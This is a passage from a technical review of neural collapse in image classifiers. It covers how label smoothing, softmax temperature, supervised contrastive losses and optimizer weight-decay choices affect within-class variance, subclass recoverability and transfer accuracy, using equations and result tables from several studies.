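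| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

All eight alternatives to plain cross-entropy produced tighter classes, and all except squared error improved ImageNet accuracy by a statistically significant margin. But features from losses that produced tighter classes generally worked worse for new tasks. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was $-0.93$. The pattern was similar on chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. On the larger of two test sets, features from plain cross-entropy were best for four of five findings and tied for best on the fifth.

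Accuracy can also improve without tighter classes. Stronger augmentation raised accuracy with plain cross-entropy from 77.0% to 77.7% but left class separation almost unchanged, at 0.353.

None of these networks had collapsed in the sense of Papyan and colleagues. Training accuracy was between 91.6% and 93.6%, well short of the terminal phase. With plain cross-entropy, about 65% of the variance was still within classes, the NC1 ratio was 21, and class separation peaked at epoch 32 of 146 and then fell. The experiment therefore compares different degrees of partial collapse, and the results may not extend to networks trained long past zero error.

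### How label smoothing tightens a class

With $C$ classes and smoothing strength $\alpha$, the target is $1-\alpha+\alpha/C$ for the correct class and $\alpha/C$ for each of the others. If the classes are "dog", "cat" and "horse" and $\alpha=0.1$, the targets for a dog are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these targets, so the score for "dog" should exceed each of the other two scores by $\ln 28$, or about 3.33.

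Plain cross-entropy has no optimal lead for the correct class, because a larger lead always lowers the loss. Once the lead is large, differences between the wrong classes' scores barely affect the loss. Suppose "dog" leads by 8 and the other two scores are equal. Raising the "cat" score by 2 and lowering the "horse" score by 2 adds only 0.002 to the loss. With label smoothing and a lead of 3.33, the same change adds 0.17, about 90 times as much. Label smoothing therefore keeps pushing the classifier to give poodles and beagles equal scores for "cat" and "horse", even if poodles look slightly more like cats.

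Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, explain this in terms of distances. The squared distance from the features $h$ to a weight vector $w_c$ is

$$\|h-w_c\|^2=\|h\|^2-2\langle h,w_c\rangle+\|w_c\|^2.$$

If the weight vectors have equal lengths, an image with equal scores for the wrong classes is equally far from their weight vectors. Label smoothing therefore moves every image close to the weight vector of its own class and to the same distance from all the others.

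They illustrated this with three ImageNet classes: toy poodles, miniature poodles and a fish, the tench. With ordinary targets, the features varied continuously between the poodles and the tench, so some poodles were more tench-like than others. Label smoothing almost erased this variation, and the poodles lay on an arc around the tench. In both cases, the two poodle classes were hard to separate. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) replies that label smoothing also moves similar classes further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. That benefit applies only to breeds that have separate labels.

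Label smoothing also removed information from the outputs. Müller and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a smaller "student" network learns from the probabilities that a trained "teacher" assigns to each class. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student reached 0.74%. Training the teacher with label smoothing lowered its error to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%, apparently because the teacher's probabilities contained less information about which digits resemble one another.

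Neither result shows that the features no longer distinguish subclasses. The plots show only the plane through three weight vectors, and the students received only outputs. Equal scores fix an image's position in at most $C-1$ directions. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so with 1,000 classes at least 1,049 directions remain in which poodles and beagles could differ without affecting the loss.

The measurements of Kornblith and colleagues fit the idea that label smoothing tightens classes mainly in the directions the classifier uses. Label smoothing cut the NC1 ratio from 21 to 9, but class separation measured by Euclidean distance, which covers all directions, rose only from 0.337 to 0.366. This is not proof, because more evenly spaced class means could also have lowered the NC1 ratio.

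### How temperature tightens a class

Cosine softmax divides each cosine by a temperature $\tau$ before converting the scores to probabilities. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a high temperature limits how far the correct class's score can rise above the other scores.

Suppose an image's features are at right angles to the weight vectors of all 999 wrong classes. To give the correct class a probability of 0.99, the features need a cosine with its weight vector of

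$$\tau\,\ln(999\times99)\approx11.5\,\tau.$$

At $\tau=0.01$ the cosine must be 0.115, so about 99% of the features' squared length can vary within the class. At $\tau=0.08$ the cosine must be 0.92, which leaves only 15%. Because the length is fixed, a high temperature also restricts variation in directions that don't affect the scores, whereas label smoothing does not do so directly.

Kornblith and colleagues varied the temperature and kept the rest of the loss the same:

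| Temperature | ImageNet | Class separation | Birdsnap | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 57.2 | 62.9 |
| 0.02 | 77.0 | 0.358 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.562 | 50.3 | 45.1 |
| 0.06 | 77.5 | 0.693 | 43.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 35.5 | 25.7 |

Varying the temperature gives stronger evidence than comparing the nine losses, which differ in many ways. Between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, but the classes became tighter and accuracy at identifying car models fell by 19 points. A gain in ImageNet accuracy therefore can't explain the lower accuracy on new tasks.

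More recently, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, studied temperature in networks with ordinary scores, whose size has no fixed limit. They describe the following sequence:

1. A high temperature makes the probabilities of all classes almost equal at the start of training.
2. To lower the loss, the network has to produce much larger scores.
3. The scores grow fastest when the strongest direction of each layer's weights lines up with the strongest direction of the features it receives. This multiplies the growth from layer to layer, but only in a few directions.
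4. Those few directions come to dominate the features. The gradients can't have a higher rank (number of independent directions) than the features, so the other directions have difficulty catching up.

The network can still classify well, because softmax can turn large scores that vary in only a few directions into distinct probabilities for many classes.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, smaller initial scores, which have the same effect as a higher temperature, reduced the rank of the final scores from 947 to 128. The drop in probe accuracy on unfamiliar data from the best layer to the last grew from 5% to 22%. This confirms the trade-off for a different form of the loss, but the geometry differs from neural collapse, in which 1,000 equally spaced class means would have a rank of 999. The compression also began early, and most of the networks never reached perfect training accuracy.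 As with the direction counts in the tunnel experiments, a low rank doesn't establish that subclasses have disappeared.

The same work suggests another explanation for why Yang and colleagues could not see the merged CIFAR-10 classes in a VGG network. A VGG-19 starts with far smaller scores than a ResNet, as if it were training at a higher temperature. Its features were already compressed at the usual temperature, and lowering the temperature reduced this compression. But Masarczyk and colleagues found that the two kinds of network still learned different solutions when their initial scores were equally large, so the size of the scores cannot be the whole explanation.

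### The effect is confined to late layers

Kornblith and colleagues also compared the networks layer by layer using centered kernel alignment. This method measures how similar each pair of images is within a layer, then how well those similarities agree between two networks. Rotating the features or scaling them all equally doesn't change the result. Whatever the loss, the networks were much alike until about the 13th of their 16 blocks and differed substantially only after that.

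Plain cross-entropy also produced more active features in the last layer, with 92.8% of values above zero, compared with under 25% for cosine softmax and squared error. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports a related pattern on handwritten digits, where label smoothing produced sparse features and most neurons responded mainly to one label. The paper proposes this pattern as a reason for the tighter clusters.

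When the researchers retrained the whole network on each new task instead of freezing it, the choice of loss made little difference. Average accuracy was 86.2% for networks first trained with plain cross-entropy and 85.6% for those first trained with squared error, even though the frozen features from squared error had been by far the worst. Retraining changes the late layers substantially, and the earlier layers were already similar across losses.

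### A collapse measure based on linear probes

Class separation compares total variances, which can mask opposite changes in different directions. In *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, Xu and Liu split the within-class variance of a ResNet-50 into two parts and tracked both during ImageNet training. The variance fell steadily in the directions spanned by the class means but kept growing in the remaining directions. This supports the theoretical argument that the loss alone does not remove variation the classifier ignores.

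The NC1 ratio avoids adding these two parts together, but directions in which the class means barely differ can dominate it, as may have happened in Parker and colleagues' CIFAR-100 measurements. In the plain networks of Kornblith and colleagues, the total variance within classes was about twice the variance between classes. The NC1 ratio was 21, but it would have been at most about 2 if the class means had differed equally in all 999 directions.

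Xu and Liu therefore propose the Variability Collapse Index,

$$\mathrm{VCI}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T^\dagger\Sigma_B)}{\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_B)},$$

where $\Sigma_T=\Sigma_W+\Sigma_B$ is the total covariance. Dividing by the total variance prevents small between-class differences from inflating the result. A VCI of 0 means complete collapse. They prove that the lowest squared-error loss a linear probe can reach on the training labels is, when the class means span $C-1$ directions,

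$$\frac{C-1}{2C}\,\mathrm{VCI}.$$

The factor in front is the loss of a probe that always gives the same answer. VCI is therefore the share of that loss that remains after fitting the best linear probe.

VCI stays the same when all features are multiplied by an invertible matrix, a change that a probe can undo with its own weights. If a network's features were stretched a hundredfold along the direction that separates poodles from beagles, a variance ratio could change greatly, but a probe could separate the breeds as well as before. A measure that predicts probe accuracy should therefore be the same before and after the stretch. This argument is exact only for probes without a weight penalty or a limit on training time, and a measure with this invariance could still be unrelated to transfer.

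Xu and Liu used two groups of ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet to test how collapse relates to transfer on ten other datasets. In the first group they varied the temperature, and tighter classes went with worse transfer on every collapse measure. In the second they varied a penalty on the cosine similarity between images of the same class. The relationship reversed for the NC1 ratio, the trace ratio and cosine distance, but not for VCI, possibly because a network can reduce this penalty by adding uninformative scatter, which makes the classes look less collapsed without helping a probe.

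The test somewhat favours VCI, because the transfer score is the average log odds on the new tasks minus the log odds of ImageNet accuracy. A network that fits ImageNet less well tends to have a higher VCI and less subtracted from its score, which could produce part of the correlation.

VCI is no better than the NC1 ratio at detecting subclasses. In the earlier two-dimensional example, two subclasses 20 standard deviations apart and a single oval cloud with the same covariance both have a VCI of about $4\times10^{-8}$. The index measures how well a probe can recover the training labels, which don't include breed.

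### Hummingbird species inside one ImageNet class

Transfer accuracy is only indirect evidence about subclasses, as in the tunnel experiments. Tight features can help when the new task has the same classes as the original one. When Kornblith and colleagues fitted a new last layer for the original 1,000 classes using only 40,000 images, the networks with tighter classes did better. This probably explains why label smoothing improved accuracy on Pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds correspond to ImageNet classes.

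Birdsnap comes closer to testing subclasses. ImageNet has one class for all hummingbirds, while Birdsnap has nine hummingbird species, so a probe that told these nine apart would be separating subclasses of a training class. But the published accuracies cover all 500 species, and nine species are too few to explain the fall from 55.4% with plain cross-entropy to 21.8% with squared error. Accuracy on the hummingbirds alone would be more informative, especially if only confusions among the nine species counted as errors.

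Even that would test new photographs rather than training images. A more direct experiment would train the same network on merged ImageNet classes with each of the nine losses, then score probes for the original classes on images that the network was trained on but the probes were not. The networks would differ only in their loss, and each original class would be a known subclass. Comparing networks at several temperatures would show whether subclass accuracy falls along with transfer accuracy as the classes tighten.

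## Supervised contrastive training, in which subclasses are learned and then lost

Cross-entropy compares each image with a classifier's weight vectors, while a contrastive loss compares images with one another. In 2020, Khosla and colleagues introduced a contrastive loss that uses class labels. Later work on this loss used the term "class collapse" for the outcome in which all images of a class receive the same embedding, the vector the network outputs. Every embedding has length one, so the inner product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them.

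Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, use a slight variant of the original formula. For an image with embedding $u$, let $P$ be the embeddings of the other images in the batch with the same label and $N$ the embeddings of those with different labels. With temperature $\tau$, the supervised contrastive loss for this image is

$$L_{\text{sup}}=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{v\in P}\log\frac{e^{u\cdot v/\tau}}{e^{u\cdot v/\tau}+\sum_{w\in N}e^{u\cdot w/\tau}}.$$

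The loss falls when $u$ moves towards images with the same label or away from the others. Suppose a poodle is at $(0.894, 0.447)$, a beagle at $(0.894, -0.447)$ and a cat at $(-1, 0)$. The cosine between the two dogs is 0.6, and at $\tau=0.5$ the loss for either dog is 0.049. If both dogs move to $(1,0)$, the loss drops to 0.018. Graf and colleagues proved in 2021 that the loss is lowest when each class is a single point and the points are equally spaced, as in neural collapse.

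Both kinds of training therefore have a collapsed optimum, but cross-entropy does not act directly on differences that the classifier ignores. The contrastive loss does, because any difference between two dogs' normalized features lowers their cosine similarity.

### Subclass accuracy over a thousand epochs

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, trained a ResNet-18 with this kind of loss on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs, using SGD and data augmentation. At intervals, they trained a linear probe to predict the 100 subclasses from the embeddings and scored it on test images.

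Subclass accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while superclass accuracy did not drop. A few subclasses, such as rockets, peaked at about 80%. The researchers plot the average over all subclasses only as a curve during training, and it ended at 26.11%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in artificial languages, but for similarities between different labels, whereas the categories that faded here shared a label.

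The final accuracy is low, but it is too high for complete collapse. By the argument of Hui and colleagues, a probe could not exceed 20% if all test images lay exactly at 20 points. (An appendix gives the number of superclasses as ten, which would lower the limit to 10%.)

The remaining subclass information is easier to see in a related experiment, in which the images had an extra channel of random values. Probes on the contrastive network reached 61.10% accuracy for superclasses and 28.13% for subclasses. A network that recognised the superclass equally often and guessed the subclass within it would score only about 12% on subclasses. The contrastive network had lost part of the distinction between subclasses but kept much of it on new images.

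### Collapse on the training images only

To explain the fall, Xue and colleagues analysed a simple model in which each input has the form

$$x=y\phi_1v_1+(s\phi_2+\mu)v_2+\rho\phi_kv_k+\xi.$$

In their example, $y=\pm1$ distinguishes dogs from cats, $s=\pm1$ distinguishes fluffy animals from smooth ones, and $\rho=\pm1$ describes something irrelevant, such as a background of grass or forest. The directions $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_k$ are perpendicular, and the $\phi$ values set the strength of each feature. The constant $\mu$ is the average value of the subclass feature. The noise $\xi$ affects one randomly chosen input coordinate.

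The network is a single linear layer, $f(x)=Wx+b$, and the loss is the spectral contrastive loss,

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x'))^2\big],$$

where $x^+$ has the same label as $x$ and $x'$ is any training example. Unlike the loss they used for the ResNet-18, this one does not fix the length of the embeddings.

Every minimizer of the supervised contrastive loss gives all training examples of a class the same embedding. Xue and colleagues prove that some minimizers still separate the subclasses on new examples, well enough for a linear probe to identify them almost perfectly.

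A small example shows how this can happen. Let $\mu=0$, and take one coordinate of the embedding, with a weight of 1 on the class feature and 1 on fluffiness. If both features have strength 1, and fluffiness counts as negative for a smooth dog, a fluffy dog gets the value 2 and a smooth dog gets 0. Each training example also has a noise value of 0.5 on a coordinate of its own. A weight of $-2$ on the fluffy dog's noise coordinate lowers its value to 1, and a weight of 2 on the smooth dog's raises its value to 1, so the training dogs now have the same value. New dogs have noise on other coordinates, where the network has learned no correction, so fluffy ones still get 2 and smooth ones 0.

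This solution amounts to memorising a correction for every training example. With 1,000 examples, its squared weights add up to 4,002. A network that gives fluffiness a weight of 0 needs no corrections, and its squared weights add up to 1. Xue and colleagues prove that when $\mu=0$, the minimizer with the smallest weights does not use the subclass feature, so no linear probe can do better than guessing the subclass of new examples.

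If $\mu$ is not zero, they prove only that the response to the subclass feature becomes very small. They treat this as equally severe in practice, but subclasses may still be separable when the difference between them is small.

### Why subclasses come first

Xue and colleagues also prove that gradient descent learns the subclass feature early if $\mu$ is not zero and $1+\mu^2>\phi_1^2$. At the start of training, when the weights are small, the first term of the loss dominates. This term increases the inner products between examples with the same label, fastest along the direction in which the class averages are largest.

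Under the stated condition, this is a direction that dogs and cats share, and it includes their average fluffiness. A network that responds to average fluffiness also responds to differences in fluffiness, so fluffy and smooth dogs move apart. If $\mu$ were zero, the class averages would contain no fluffiness and the first term would not favour the feature. The early learning in this theorem is therefore a side effect of something both classes share. In Yang and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the subclasses separate because hidden units start with different random weights.

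The later loss of subclasses has been observed but not proved. In a simulation with three-dimensional embeddings, all four combinations of class and fluffiness formed separate groups by epoch 45, and then the two groups within each class merged. The response to the subclass feature peaked almost exactly when the second part of the gradient, which opposes further growth, became as large as the first.

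Xue and colleagues conjecture that the subclass feature is lost because gradient descent tends toward simpler solutions, such as those with small weights. The simulated training used no weight decay, so any such tendency would have to come from gradient descent itself. They note that researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent tends toward small weights or low rank in problems of this kind.

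The theorems also require the number of input dimensions to be much larger than the square of the number of augmented training examples. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions, so the training set would have to contain far fewer than 55 augmented examples. The simulation was far from meeting this condition, with 5,000 augmented examples in 2,000 dimensions, but it still showed subclasses being learned and then lost. The effect may therefore depend less on this condition than the proofs do.

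### Pushing images of the same class apart

The most direct remedy is to add a loss that separates images within a class. Chen and colleagues combine two terms, $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{sup}}+\alpha L_{\text{within}}$, where

$$L_{\text{within}}=-\log\frac{e^{u\cdot u'/\tau}}{\sum_{v\in P}e^{u\cdot v/\tau}}$$

and $u'$ is the embedding of an augmented copy of the same image. The added term keeps an image close to its own copy and pushes it away from other images with the same label. For two classes, they prove that a range of $\alpha$ above 2/3 exists in which splitting each class into two points gives a lower loss than either exact collapse or spreading every class evenly over the whole sphere.

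The theorem does not imply that the poodles will gather at one of the two points and the beagles at the other. As in the unconstrained features model, swapping a poodle with a beagle, together with their augmented copies, leaves the loss unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that something else has to keep similar images together, and that data augmentation can do this. When they trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, subclass accuracy fell by 35.4 percentage points, although the embeddings within each class were still spread out.

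They tested the remedy by training small vision transformers on coarse labels and fitting linear probes for the finer ones. They grouped CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles, MNIST into digits below 5 and the rest, and TinyImageNet's 200 classes into 67 groups. In the uneven version of CIFAR-100, some subclasses had only a tenth as many training images as others. InfoNCE is a contrastive loss that ignores labels and treats only copies of the same image as matching. All the contrastive networks also had a cross-entropy output, trained at the same time.

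| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, uneven | MNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.1 | 54.2 | 56.4 | 98.7 | 44.4 |
| InfoNCE | 77.6 | 60.5 | 56.4 | 98.4 | 44.9 |
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8 | 56.1 | 49.8 | 95.4 | 43.9 |
| Supervised contrastive and InfoNCE | 77.6 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 98.6 | 46.1 |
| Supervised contrastive and within-class term | 77.1 | 58.7 | 53.5 | 98.5 | 45.8 |
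| The same, with autoencoder features | 79.1 | 65.0 | 59.7 | 99.0 | 49.6 |

The within-class term raised subclass accuracy by 7.3 points on average. Most of this came from CIFAR-10, where the gain was 25.3 points, compared with an average of 2.8 on the other four datasets. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels, since a network can collapse two classes more easily than 20. Compared with plain cross-entropy, the average gain was only about 1.8 points.

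The last row adds features from an autoencoder, a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct images. These features improve the probe's accuracy, but the improvement does not show that the contrastive network kept more information, because the extra information comes from the autoencoder.

Xue and colleagues tested a similar remedy on their ResNet-18. Giving a label-free contrastive loss 20% of the total weight raised the final subclass accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 26.11% to 41.37%. They also prove that, in their linear model, the smallest-norm minimizer of such a combined loss can keep both the class and the subclass feature, even when each loss alone would miss one of them.

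### The exact condition for avoiding collapse

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, work out how much label-free loss is enough. They give it a share $\alpha$ of the total and the supervised loss the rest. With $C$ classes of $n$ images each, and embeddings with at least $Cn-1$ dimensions, the optimum avoids class collapse if and only if

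$$\alpha>\frac{Cn-1+E}{n(C-1+E)},\qquad E=e^{C/((C-1)\tau)}.$$

For the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, with 2,500 images each, this requires a share of about 74% at a temperature of 0.5. At the more usual temperature of 0.1, less than 0.1% is enough. Lee and colleagues account for training in batches by replacing $n$ with the number of images per class in a batch. For 20 classes and batches of 512, the required share at a temperature of 0.1 is then about 4%.

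They measured the variance within classes for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and it matched the predictions closely. The embeddings had only 128 dimensions, far fewer than the theorem assumes.

Avoiding collapse does not guarantee that subclasses are kept. At the optimum, any two images of the same class are equally far apart, so a poodle is as far from another poodle as from a beagle. The variance within the class is above zero, but the positions of the images contain no information about breed. As in the theory of Chen and colleagues, they can contain such information only because a real network cannot place every image freely.

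Lee and colleagues object to Chen and colleagues' within-class term because, used alone, it can place images of different classes closer together than images of the same class. They recommend the ordinary label-free loss, InfoNCE, instead. Chen and colleagues' subclass accuracy results do not support this recommendation. Combined with the supervised loss, the within-class term beat InfoNCE by 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.5 on its uneven version, and the two differed by at most half a point on the other datasets.

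Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and fitted probes for 11 other datasets, but did not measure accuracy on subclasses of the training labels. Raising the label-free loss's share of the training loss from 0 to 50% increased the variance within classes from 0.014 to 0.133, on a scale where total variance cannot exceed 1. The probes' average accuracy rose only from 68.00% to 69.06%, and it fell to 63.06% with the label-free loss alone.

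The gain is small partly because they measured the variance at the output of the projector, a small extra network that they removed before fitting the probes. Images of a class can have nearly identical projector outputs even when their features before the projector still differ.

### Comparison with cross-entropy

Yang and colleagues trained a cross-entropy network on CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into five labels, and recovered the original classes with over 93% accuracy. The contrastive network of Xue and colleagues ended at 26.11% on the subclasses of CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is the harder dataset, but that seems to explain less than half of the gap. When Chen and colleagues trained with the supervised contrastive loss on all the original classes, accuracy was 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and 67.5% on CIFAR-100.

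Both groups scored their probes on test images, so the difference between training and test images cannot explain the gap between their results. The difference between clustering and probing cannot explain it either, because Yang and colleagues had the harder test and still got the higher score. They first had to find the classes by clustering, while Xue and colleagues fitted their probe with the true subclass labels.

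The choice of superclasses remains a plausible explanation. Yang and colleagues merged classes almost at random, and their maps showed more overlap between subclasses when they used the natural groups of CIFAR-100. When Chen and colleagues used cross-entropy to train a network on animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, subclass accuracy was 71.1%, far below 93%. But they also used a different network and two labels instead of five, so the natural grouping may not explain the whole drop. None of these studies trained a contrastive network on random superclasses, which would separate the effect of the grouping from that of the loss.

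The evidence on the supervised contrastive loss is mixed. Under the same conditions, it scored 19.3 points lower than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 but 1.9 points higher on CIFAR-100. On Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog breed photographs, the two were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.9%. However, the contrastive networks also had a cross-entropy output, which may have helped preserve subclasses.

Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks without that output on the datasets that Sohoni and colleagues used, then clustered the features. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well the clusters matched the hidden subclasses. On the skin lesions of ISIC, contrastive training scored 92.5, compared with 74.0 for Sohoni and colleagues' method. But it scored lower on Waterbirds, with 47.1 against 56.3, and on CelebA, with 19.4 against 24.2. The contrastive loss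 therefore does not always make subclasses harder to find.

The largest discrepancy is between two networks trained with a supervised contrastive loss on the same natural superclasses of CIFAR-100. Probes for the 100 subclasses reached 56.1% in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 26.11% in Xue and colleagues' experiment. The first network was a vision transformer with an added cross-entropy output, trained for 600 epochs with AdamW and no weight decay. The second was a ResNet-18 trained for 1,000 epochs with SGD. Both experiments used the same superclasses and the same general type of loss, so the architecture, the added output or the training procedure must have made a large difference.

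## Optimizers, weight decay and training length, up to language models

The two contrastive networks that differed so much on the subclasses of CIFAR-100 also had different optimizers, but neither group tested whether this mattered. For ordinary cross-entropy classifiers, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared six optimizers in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* and concluded that neural collapse does not occur under AdamW. The measurements don't support the inference that within-class variance survives in the many networks that engineers now train with AdamW.

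### Two ways to apply weight decay

Let $W$ be the weights, $\nabla L$ the gradient of the loss, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\beta$ the momentum and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay. Coupled weight decay adds the pull towards zero to the gradient before the optimizer processes it:

$$V_{t+1}=\beta V_t+\nabla L+\lambda W_t,\qquad W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta V_{t+1}.$$

Decoupled weight decay leaves the gradient alone and shrinks the weights directly:

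$$V_{t+1}=\beta V_t+\nabla L,\qquad W_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)W_t-\eta V_{t+1}.$$

These are the rules for SGD, and without momentum they are identical. The choice between them matters much more in Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients so that all weights move at a similar pace. Adam divides coupled decay along with the gradient, whereas AdamW, the decoupled version, applies the decay separately.

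The difference is easy to see in sign gradient descent, a simplified form of Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient. Suppose a weight is 2, the loss gradient is $-0.0004$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, so the pull $\lambda W$ is 0.001. Coupled decay adds the pull to the gradient before taking the sign. The sum is $0.0006$, so the weight shrinks by a full step $\eta$. Decoupled decay takes the sign of the gradient first, which gives $-1$, and then adds the pull, so the weight grows by $0.999\eta$. If the gradient kept its sign, the weight would keep growing until it reached $1/\lambda=2{,}000$. Decoupled decay of the usual strength therefore has little effect late in training, when the loss gradients are small and coupled decay can easily outweigh them.

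### Six optimizers compared

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues trained ResNet9 and VGG9 networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They used SGD, Adam and Signum (sign gradient descent with momentum), each with coupled and decoupled weight decay. Combining these with three learning rates, six momentum values and six weight decay strengths gave 3,888 runs of 200 epochs each. About 2,500 reached 99% training accuracy, and the researchers analysed only those.

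The table shows the final values for a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, in a setup modelled on Papyan and colleagues' work. A "W" at the end of an optimizer's name marks decoupled weight decay. NC2 measures how far the class means are from equally spaced, and NC3 measures the distance between the classifier and the class means after both are scaled to length one. NC0 is a new measure based on the sum of the classifier's weight vectors.

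| Optimizer | NC1 ratio | Change in NC1 since the start | NC2 | NC3 | NC0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | −99.3% | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
| SGDW | 0.26 | −96.3% | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Adam | 0.04 | −99.5% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | −97.2% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 5.33 |
| Signum | 0.13 | −98.1% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SignumW | 0.30 | −95.7% | 1.15 | 1.40 | 3,185.69 |

Under AdamW, the NC1 ratio still fell from about 7 to 0.20. If the class means were equally spaced, a ratio of 0.20 would put a typical image 0.47 times as far from its class mean as that mean is from the global mean, counting only the directions the ratio covers. The figure is 0.24 for SGD and 0.21 for Adam, so AdamW left about twice as much scatter as the other two, but far less than the network had at the start. AdamW fell further short on the other properties. It reduced NC2 by only 32.4%, compared with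 63.0% for SGD, and NC3 by 45.2%, compared with 75.1%.

Even the difference in NC1 disappears with other settings. For four of the optimizers, the researchers also reported the run with the lowest NC3. AdamW's run used a weight decay of 5 and ended with an NC1 ratio of 0.01 and an NC2 of 0.14, compared with 0.02 and 0.19 for SGD and 0.04 and 0.23 for Adam. The features had collapsed at least as far under AdamW as under SGD or Adam, and the class means were more evenly spaced. Only NC0, at 8.09, and NC3, at 0.49, stayed well above the values for the other optimizers. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues call this "partial neural collapse". For this network, "no neural collapse under AdamW" does not mean that the images of a class stayed spread out.

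### A condition on the classifier alone

The case against full collapse under AdamW rests largely on NC0. Collapse requires the weight vectors to add up to zero, and the proof is short. With equally large classes, the centred class means add up to zero by definition. NC3 makes every weight vector the same multiple $a$ of its centred class mean, so

$$\sum_c w_c=a\sum_c(\mu_c-\mu_G)=0.$$

If the sum of the weight vectors stays away from zero relative to their size, full neural collapse has not happened. But the vectors can also add up to zero in a network with no collapse at all. NC0 also doesn't involve the features, so it doesn't directly measure variability collapse.

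Under SGD, only weight decay can change this sum. If a network with the labels "dog", "cat" and "horse" gives a dog the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss gradient moves the three weight vectors in proportion to $0.3h$, $-0.2h$ and $-0.1h$, which add up to zero. Writing $\alpha_t=\|\sum_c w_c\|^2/C$ for the squared sum after $t$ steps, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues prove that decoupled decay gives

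$$\alpha_t=(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}\,\alpha_0,$$

which goes to zero whenever $0<\eta\lambda<2$. With coupled decay the sum also vanishes exponentially, provided that $0<\eta\lambda<2(1+\beta)$. Both results hold for any network with a linear last layer trained on cross-entropy at a constant learning rate.

Sign gradient descent breaks the balance. Where the feature $h$ is positive, it turns the three changes into $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$, which add up to $-1$. The theorems for this optimizer cover a much simpler case, in which the features already have the collapsed arrangement, each class has one example and only the classifier learns, starting from zero. With decoupled decay, $\alpha_t$ then rises steadily towards

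$$\frac{(C-2)^2}{\lambda^2}.$$

With coupled decay, some schedule of falling learning rates brings $\alpha_t$ to zero. (The paper's overview table lists these two results the wrong way round, but the theorems and their proofs agree with each other.)

The theorem about decoupled decay assumes that no variation remains within classes, so it cannot show that AdamW preserves any. It is also compatible with a classifier that makes the same predictions as a fully collapsed one. With three classes, the weight vectors approach $(1,-1,-1)/\lambda$, $(-1,1,-1)/\lambda$ and $(-1,-1,1)/\lambda$. Their average is $(-1,-1,-1)/(3\lambda)$. Subtracting this average from each vector changes every class score by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The first vector becomes $(4,-2,-2)/(3\lambda)$, which points along the centred mean of its class. The classifier in the theorem is therefore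 perfectly aligned except for a shared component that affects neither the predictions nor the gradients that reach the features.

The same shared component may account for part of AdamW's poor NC3, which compares the class means with the classifier weights without first subtracting the average weight vector. A classifier at right angles to the class means has an NC3 of 1.41. SignumW ended at 1.40 with a very large NC0, as one would expect if the shared component were much larger than the rest of the classifier. Recomputing NC3 after subtracting the average weight vector would show how much misalignment remains. It would not change AdamW's weak NC2 in the table, because NC2 depends only on the features.

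### The strength of the decay

Coupling matters under SGD mainly because of momentum. With coupled decay, momentum accumulates the decay terms from earlier steps. For small $\eta\lambda$, the sum of the weight vectors shrinks by a fraction of about $\eta\lambda/(1-\beta)$ per step, compared with $\eta\lambda$ for decoupled decay. With momentum $\beta = 0.9$, coupled decay shrinks the sum about ten times as fast for the same $\eta$ and $\lambda$.

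The results in the table fit this account. If the SGDW run used a learning rate of 0.0679 and a weight decay of 0.0005, both of which Zhao, Cheng and colleagues included in their search, the theorem predicts a 69% fall in NC0 over 200 epochs. The measured fall was 68.9%. SGDW's higher NC1 ratio may have the same cause, since its best run, with a decay of 0.05, reached 0.01.

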